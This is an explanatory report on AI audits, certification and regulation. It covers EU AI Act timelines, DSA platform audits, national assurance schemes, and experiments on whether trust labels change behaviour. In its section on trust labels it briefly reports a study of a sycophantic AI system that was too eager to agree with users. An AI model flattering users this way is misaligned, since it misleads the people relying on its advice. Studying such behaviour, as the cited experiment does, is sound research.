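The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The new dates, from Data Protection Report (2026), appear below with other European deadlines.

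| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties began for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gained the power to fine those developers |
| December 9, 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive begins to replace the old rules |
| January 2027 | ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox must meet the extra duties of very large platforms and search engines |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
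| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

### What following a standard proves

A *harmonized standard* is a technical standard that a European standards organization writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. If a standard covers record-keeping but not human oversight, the provider still has to prove that its human oversight is adequate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, because an international standard can do so only after the EU adopts and lists it.

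The presumption makes it easier to show compliance, but authorities can still investigate. They can also order changes to a system that fully complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider could follow every standard for hiring software and still have to withdraw a product that turned out to reject qualified applicants because of a disability.

### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

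The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but the Act does not expressly require an outside evaluator. The EU left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) call outside assessment arguably the most disputed measure in the drafting of the Code. They note that the EU already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers. They also argue that small companies building on a powerful model cannot demand proof of safety from the model's developer the way a carmaker can from a parts supplier. Without an independent assessment, each company would have to test the model itself or accept the risk.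 They would excuse a developer from outside assessment only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

Signatories to the final Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. The Code suggests searching through a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that skips the evaluation for this reason must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

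The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. If a developer releases a smaller version of an assessed model, and it scores no higher on the relevant tests, another outside evaluation might reveal little. But the developer makes the comparison, and a weaker model can still have worse safeguards. The developer has to justify using either exception in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary, or nothing if the developer considers publication unnecessary.

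OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists. Signing it does not create the presumption of compliance that comes with such a standard, and by its own terms the Code is not conclusive evidence. The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets fines. The amended Act requires the Commission to assess whether the Code covers developers' legal duties and to publish its view of the Code's adequacy, but no longer lets the Commission make a code generally valid throughout the EU.

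The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a developer has given it insufficient information. The Commission could therefore still appoint an outside evaluator for a developer that had used one of the exceptions to avoid one.

### Compliance and evidence in injury cases

A regulator's presumption does not settle a claim by an injured person. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury or other covered damage, but not that anyone was careless. Each member country must write the rules into its own law.

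If the customer whose liver was damaged by the chatbot's advice lived in Belgium and used a version first sold in 2027, the court would ask whether the chatbot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account the relevant safety requirements. Following a harmonized standard could help the company, but it is not a defense. The company would have a defense if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but a voluntary standard would not normally count as a legal requirement.

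Breaking a safety rule has a stronger legal effect than following one. If the customer shows that the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive also makes audit reports easier to obtain. Courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants less access to a company's documents than American discovery does. Once the customer presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can now order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Judges must protect trade secrets but may still let her see the evidence. If the company withholds its complaint log or audit report despite such an order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

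She may still be unable to explain how the model produced the bad advice. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a careful audit of the version she used might help it do so.

These rules cover injury, property damage and some data loss, but not discrimination, so an applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have to bring another kind of claim. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

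### What the first platform audits found

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required outside audits of very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether a service has met its duties under the DSA, including those to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children. Many of those risks depend on recommendation algorithms, which makes these audits Europe's largest test so far of compulsory outside checks on AI.

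Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the independence rules. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, work for it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

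Zornetta found that in the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's public disclosures. This is evidence for outside checks, because the platforms published those disclosures knowing that an auditor would examine them.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of reports. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly reviewing its own work.

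| Auditors' opinions | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse because failing a single obligation is generally enough to make them negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). In the second year, platforms did worst on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of the services a negative opinion on that duty.

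The fall from 11% to 6% may overstate the platforms' improvement. Each year's three percentages add up to 100, so they apparently leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. The second year also included four newly audited services, one of which received a fully positive report.

### How critics judged those audits

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objected most strongly to what auditors left out. EY, Facebook's auditor, gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Yet EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel found nothing in the DSA that lets auditors skip a duty under investigation. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted their conclusions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte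 and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

Auditors also let platforms help define compliance. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY often used the law's wording together with Meta's own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook blocked users for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient, but EY did not question it in its report. Illinois's auditors may face the same problem when they check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

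Testing was also limited. EY described inspecting one submission to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. Holznagel saw no sign that auditors had sent large numbers of reports to see how platforms responded. In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, so the report does not establish whether YouTube's recommendations push people toward harmful videos.

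X, formerly Twitter, had a stricter auditor, FTI Consulting, which reached conclusions on X's risk management despite an open Commission investigation. Some were negative, including a finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected the risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. In KPMG's comparison, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second year.

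Companies can have legitimate reasons to change auditors, and some European laws require it. But the DSA doesn't stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one. Albert asked whether auditors were already too dependent on their clients.

The Commission was more positive. One of its officials said that the first auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting faults (Bertuzzi, 2024). The official also said that the Commission was watching for problems in the audit market.

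A platform that receives a negative audit must respond within a month and explain any recommendation it rejects, but it is not automatically penalized. The Commission can use the audit in an investigation, but it makes its own legal findings before imposing a fine. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) shows how little may change in the meantime. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row in the third round of reports, which platforms were still publishing in early December 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites.

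OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon be subject to these audits. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. If OpenAI follows the first platforms' timetable, its auditor will finish the first report around the start of 2028. The auditor will have to examine risks such as harm to minors and elections. A test of whether OpenAI's models could help someone build a weapon would still fall under the Code of Practice.

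### The United Kingdom builds a profession

The British government is encouraging AI assurance without requiring companies to buy it. Its September 2025 roadmap starts from doubts about the quality of the assurance already on sale. It cites research suggesting as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. At the time, none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance had been issued by an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

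The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of audits: registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Certifying a method, such as a particular bias test, might imply that experts agree on it when they don't, and could discourage firms from improving it. Certification can also be expensive and slow. Under one international scheme, certifying cybersecurity products took an average of six months to a year. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services differ so much that few requirements would suit them all.

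The government also thought it too early to create a regulated profession. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year developing a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a description of the information they need from clients. A register or professional certificate could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditors because auditing is one of the more developed specialties. Research for the government had found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical performance, and that firms mostly trained their own staff because there were few practical courses.

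By developing the auditing profession first, the UK avoids New York City's mistake of requiring audits before auditors had agreed on how to do them. But demand for auditors may grow slowly if nobody has to hire them. The UK government admitted that market incentives to invest in new methods were weak and promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

By June 2026, the consortium had begun dividing up the work. WiredGov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, is leading the work on professional standards, and the trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory, which specializes in measurement, and the AI Security Institute are working on innovation and ways to measure AI. UKAS is separately developing accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

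The fund was supposed to open for applications in spring 2026. techUK's *One year on*, a program for an event marking the roadmap's anniversary, still lists what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications", which suggests a delay. The event also covers the laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement. So far, progress consists mostly of organizations and plans, and British buyers still have no official register of qualified AI auditors.

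### Singapore's pilot

Singapore began with practical tests. In February 2025, its media and technology regulator launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit the regulator owns. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a government announcement from MDDI, gives the pilot's aims as shaping future standards and helping the market for outside testing grow.

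A Singapore pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organizations that used generative AI in ten industries (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*). Each pair tested a working application rather than the model underneath it. The AI Verify Foundation published the results in May 2025 as 17 case studies and general lessons. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the foundation's main report, describes the purpose as helping to "codify emerging norms and best practices".

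The main lesson was that risks depend on the setting. TechNode Global reports that they vary with factors such as industry, use, culture, language and organization, and that the advice was to involve subject experts throughout an application's life. A general test of the pharmacy chatbot's model might leave out local brands of painkiller and customers who switch between English and Malay in one sentence, both of which a pharmacist in Singapore would think to include.

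According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), human experts were also essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The testers could seldom use ready-made test data and often had to write realistic questions themselves. They found AI models useful for grading large numbers of answers, but only if people designed the grading carefully and checked samples of it. Testing an application's intermediate steps could reveal faults that didn't show in the final answers. For the chatbot, this might mean checking whether it retrieved the right drug label before checking the dose it recommended.

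These lessons came from volunteers, and companies with poor systems had little reason to join. The pilot did not measure whether tested applications caused less harm afterward. It also gave participants no certificate or legal protection. Singapore used the results to draft a voluntary testing guide for other companies, and in July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing program called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

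### South Korea and China

South Korea uses public purchasing to encourage certification. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, companies must make an effort to get "high-impact" AI verified or certified before offering it. Government bodies must give priority consideration to verified or certified products when they buy such systems. A company that skips certification can still sell its product, but it may lose government contracts.

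Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Under an official technical document from February 2024, a company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The document requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

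Clear pass marks make results easier to compare, but a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The forbidden content also includes political speech that the government opposes, so the test partly measures how well a company censors its model.

### Who assesses, and what follows

| System | Who may assess | Is it compulsory? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
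| EU: most high-risk uses | The provider itself | From December 2, 2027 | The provider needs it to sell; following a harmonized standard creates a presumption of conformity |
| EU: some biometric systems and regulated products | A notified body | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider needs a certificate to sell |
| EU: most capable general models | Qualified independent evaluators | Only for developers that sign the Code, with exceptions | Helps demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive |
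| EU: very large platforms and search engines | An independent auditor chosen by the company | Every year | The company must answer criticisms; the Commission may use the report |
| United Kingdom's roadmap | Any assurance firm | No | None |
| Singapore's pilot | Specialist testing firms | No | None |
| South Korea: high-impact AI | Verification and certification bodies | No, but the law encourages it | Priority consideration in government purchasing |
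| China: many public generative AI services | The provider or an outside firm | Before launch | Needed for the official filing |

An assessment done for one authority will often be of little use to another. A New York bias audit of hiring software could supply some of the evidence for the self-assessment the EU requires, but it would not cover the software's accuracy, security or human oversight.

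## Do audits and safety labels win customers' trust?

In some experiments, people reported more trust in an AI system when it had a certification label, but in others the label made no measurable difference. Few studies have looked at what people do when their own money is at stake. A seal can also attract companies that don't deserve it, as happened with one of the best-known online privacy seals.

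A customer may tell a researcher that she trusts a pharmacy chatbot because it carries a safety seal, but still ask the pharmacist about her painkillers. Whether she should trust the chatbot is a separate question that depends on the doses it recommends. If the seal persuades her to rely on a dangerous chatbot, she is worse off than if there had been no seal.

### What the public wants

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm from AI, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). More than half thought slowing AI development would be good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues cite polling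 in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct government testing.

These polls show that people want outside checks, but not that they would be reassured if a company passed one. Someone can support safety standards for AI companies and still refuse to use a chatbot that meets them. Brundage and colleagues also cite research from several industries in which audits made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting alone did. Experiments on AI have had less consistent results.

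### Labels on imaginary products

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, found that labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a model worked.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first, 128 people imagined applying to a company that used AI to decide whom to interview. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it rated their intention to use such systems 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw no label. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the rating by 2.2 points, and a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it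 by 2.5.

Those participants were recruited through social media and direct messages, and most were young and lived in Germany. The effect was smaller in the third experiment, which used 846 people recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated two systems. One group saw a label on only the first system, and the other saw no labels.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system, labeled | First system, unlabeled | Second system, after a labeled one | Second system, after an unlabeled one |
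|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised the average intention to use the first system by about 0.6 points, from slightly unwilling to neutral. It also lowered the intention to use the second system, which had no label, by about 0.3 points compared with the other group. The small difference in trust in the second system's goodwill could be due to chance. The label had about the same effect for high-stakes systems that judged job or university applications as for low-stakes ones that recommended music or television series, unlike in the 2023 study.

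If real customers react the same way, careful companies that can't afford a label could lose business. But the unlabeled systems in the third experiment came with a note saying they had not received a label, which may have made people suspicious and caused part of the gap. De Almeida and colleagues also did not check whether people understood the label, and the systems were hypothetical, so nobody used them.

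The list of seven principles in the second experiment raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.55 points compared with the simple label, even though it contained no evidence about how well the system worked. A company could therefore make a label more persuasive without telling customers anything more about its product.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary voice assistants and smart fridges with a three-level label for data security and privacy. The higher the level, the more participants trusted the product and the more extra they said they would pay for it. Pfeuffer reports very strong statistical evidence for both trends but no standard effect size. Participants evidently understood which level was better, but the study did not test whether they knew what a company had to do to reach it.

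People trusted an unlabeled product about as much as one with the middle rating. A company that expects the lowest rating therefore has a reason to avoid a voluntary label.

### A certificate that made little difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an advisor should invest. One group got an AI advisor with no information about its quality. A second group's AI had a certificate from TÜV, a German organization known for inspecting cars. A third group was told that computers had formally verified the AI, meaning they had proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. The fourth group got a certified human advisor.

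| AI advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and average investment could easily be due to chance. The type of quality check explained only about 0.3% of the variation in how much people invested in the AI advisors. Tausch and colleagues think the higher median for the verified advisor hints at a real effect, but their statistical tests do not support this. The participants also had no real money at stake.

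This certificate may have had less effect than de Almeida's label partly because of its wording. Participants read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", whereas de Almeida's participants read that a certified system met the criteria for trustworthy AI. An honest warning may make a label less persuasive, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

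People who read about the mathematical proof felt they had a clearer idea of how the advisor worked (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among those given no information). The researchers did not test whether that idea was correct, and could not tell whether people had used the information in their decisions. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which AI seals generally had no effect on trust, although a seal did increase trust among people who already trusted the organization that issued it.

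Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that their advisor had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The first group trusted its advisor far more, by 1.25 standard deviations, even though both groups had read that market conditions contributed to the result. Luck could therefore win or lose a company its customers' trust, whether or not it is certified.

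A certificate may also make people more disappointed when a system fails. OwnYourAI, a website that summarizes AI research, describes an experiment in which people were slightly less watchful before using a certified system than an uncertified one (3.67 compared with 3.87 on the study's scale). When the system proved unreliable, people were more disappointed if it had been certified.

### When people had money at stake

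Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, measured choices instead of opinions. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned an extra £0.10 for each correct answer.

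Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about quality, while others saw each system's score on an accuracy test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. A high score therefore worked like a seal from a lenient auditor, and its value depended on how many bad systems were on offer. The table shows what someone could expect from choosing a high-scoring system at random.

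| Bad systems among the ten | Good systems among those with high scores | Expected share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% |

Earlier studies led Erlei and colleagues to expect that people would get about 55% right without help. When nine of the ten systems were bad, someone who trusted the high scores would therefore do worse than someone who ignored the AI.

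Participants who saw the scores avoided bad systems much more often and earned more, but the benefit shrank when nearly all the systems were bad. They did not use AI more often overall. A wrong choice cost participants money, so this is better evidence than a survey would be that a simple disclosure can help people choose. However, participants also learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a pharmacy customer who takes a slightly excessive dose may never learn of the mistake.

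Thirty of the 330 participants saw enough information to identify the one good system among the ten. They used it for only about 58% of their decisions, and earned about 20% less than if they had always used it. Even accurate information does not guarantee that people will rely on a good product as much as they should.

Warnings can also change people's trust without much changing their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that was too eager to agree with its users. A label disclosing this slightly reduced people's trust in the system's morals (by 0.18 standard deviations) and their stated likelihood of returning (by 0.15), but the warnings did little to make people less susceptible to its advice. Although the experiment tested warnings rather than certificates, it is a reason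 to doubt that a change in reported trust leads to an equal change in behavior.

### The TRUSTe seal

Researchers can rarely check whether companies with a real seal are better than those without one, but Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School did so for TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. His 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically.

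Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so the fact that many uncertified sites were too simple to do much harm does not fully explain it. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to have some limited value.

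Almost 95% of TRUSTe's certified sites had no such mark against them. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Part of the disagreement may come from what each side measured. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. A certified site could therefore still offer a harmful download, and a visitor who saw the seal might not know that.

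A weak seal can attract bad companies because they have more to gain from it. Suppose 900 careful companies and 100 careless ones sell chatbots. The careful ones already have good reputations, so only 20% of them apply for a seal, but half of the careless ones do. If the certifier accepts every applicant, it certifies 180 careful companies and 50 careless ones.

| Certifier's policy | Careless companies among those with the seal | Careless companies among those without it |
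|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 22% (50 of 230) | 6% (50 of 770) |
| Rejects 80% of careless applicants | 5% (10 of 190) | 11% (90 of 810) |

A customer should trust a company less if it has the lenient certifier's seal, but more if it has the stricter certifier's, even though the same companies applied. A Bayesian calculation of how informative a pass is therefore has to start with the companies that apply, which may be worse than the average company.

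Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns money from each seal it issues and nothing for turning an applicant away. A rejection rate does not show whether the rules are tough enough. TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate could mean that it caught most of the bad applicants or only a few.

### Seals that nobody rechecked

In a 2014 case, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews between 2006 and January 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order bars it from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs (FTC, 2015).

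PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), a reposted news story, includes TRUSTe's defense that it had missed less than 10% of its scheduled yearly reviews. The company said the missed reviews were for clients with contracts longer than one year. Most of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year.

If that is accurate, TRUSTe carried out most of its reviews. But its seals all looked alike, so a visitor to a website could not tell whether TRUSTe had skipped that site's review. The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's promises about its own work, and did not establish that the companies TRUSTe failed to review had mishandled anyone's data. A missed review could matter more for an AI product, because its maker may have replaced the model several times in a year.

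### What business buyers ask for

Companies that buy software commonly ask vendors for proof of an outside check. Many request a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a vendor's security and related controls. Some have extended this practice to AI. Microsoft, for example, has asked some sellers of AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certification under its supplier rules.

Such a requirement can make a certificate commercially valuable even if nobody at the buying company trusts it much. Suppose the pharmacy chain considers only certified vendors, and five of 12 chatbot makers qualify. The chain has ruled out the other seven, but it can't use the certificate to work out which of the five makers' chatbots gives the fewest dangerous doses. The purchasing team may also want the certificate mainly to show its managers that it followed procedure.

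The experiments with consumers provide little evidence about these buyers. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professionals who purchase AI for banks might respond more strongly to certification because they understand it better, but their study tested only ordinary users. It would help to compare how often similar vendors win contracts before and after certification, and to count failures in the products customers bought. A vendor's testimonial that a certificate "closed the deal" can't establish how certification affects sales or how often the products fail.

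### Do insurers charge less?

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so lower prices for audited products would be good evidence that they believe the audits. So far, most seem to make little use of AI tests. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that technology companies can add AI cover to an ordinary policy for professional mistakes without having their models evaluated. Insurers base the price on the company's revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, so the maker of the pharmacy chatbot could halve its dosing errors and still pay the same premium.

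Insurers have trouble using test scores because the scores depend on the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the setting. An insurer covering bad weather can agree in advance to pay when a particular weather station records a certain amount of rain, but no similarly neutral instrument exists for measuring a chatbot's error rate.

Meanwhile, many insurers are reducing what they cover. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes new AI exclusions in insurance for cyberattacks, professional mistakes, company directors and employment disputes. Because each type of policy is changing separately, a company may have a loss that none of them covers. Standard wording that became available in January 2026 also lets insurers exclude some injuries and property damage involving AI from general business policies. A safety certificate does not override an exclusion,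 so the chatbot's maker should check whether its policies would cover the customer with the damaged liver.

A few specialist insurers use certificates. According to AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents, the AIUC-1 standard links premiums to certification results, so an agent that breaks fewer rules in simulated attacks should cost less to insure. The site also reports that outside validation speeds up an insurer's review, and that $5 million of cover typically costs a mid-sized company $15,000 to $45,000 a year. The market is young, and these claims don't show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

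Even a generous discount on insurance might not pay for an audit, since a 20% reduction on a $30,000 premium would save $6,000 a year. A certificate could be worth much more if an insurer would otherwise refuse to cover the product. To show that the certificate predicts losses, insurers would have to publish claims data for certified and uncertified products of the same kind.

### How a customer could judge a seal

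Customers first need to know that a seal is real. Amtivo, a company that sells certification, showed British people ten genuine trust marks and three it had invented, including one from a fictitious "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme". About one in three people fell for the fakes, according to Amtivo. The company benefits if people worry about false certificates, but a well-designed logo could plausibly fool someone.

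The seal on the pharmacy chatbot should therefore link to a page on the certifier's website, not the chatbot maker's. That page could answer most of a careful customer's questions.

| What the page should show | What the customer can find out |
|---|---|
| The product and version that the certificate covers | Whether the seal is genuine and applies to this chatbot |
| What the certifier tested, and what it did not | Whether "safe" refers to doses, privacy or only office procedures |
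| The result and the minimum needed to pass | Whether the chatbot did well or barely passed |
| The dates of the last review and the next one | Whether the certifier has missed a review |
| How many applicants it refused and how many seals it withdrew | Whether anyone ever fails |
| How often certified products later caused harm, compared with similar uncertified ones | Whether the seal identifies safer products |

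Comparing later harm from certified and uncertified chatbots is the most useful item and the hardest to produce. Certified chatbots may have more users, so the comparison would need to use dangerous answers per 100,000 questions instead of total complaints. An outside researcher should make it, as Edelman did for TRUSTe, because a certifier has a reason to undercount failures.

Most customers will not read such a page, so the label should contain one or two facts they can use. "Six excessive doses in 2,000 test questions, October 2026" would be only slightly longer than "certified trustworthy AI", and customers could compare it with another chatbot's result if the same test was used for both. Journalists, researchers and the pharmacy chain's purchasing staff could check the rest of the page.
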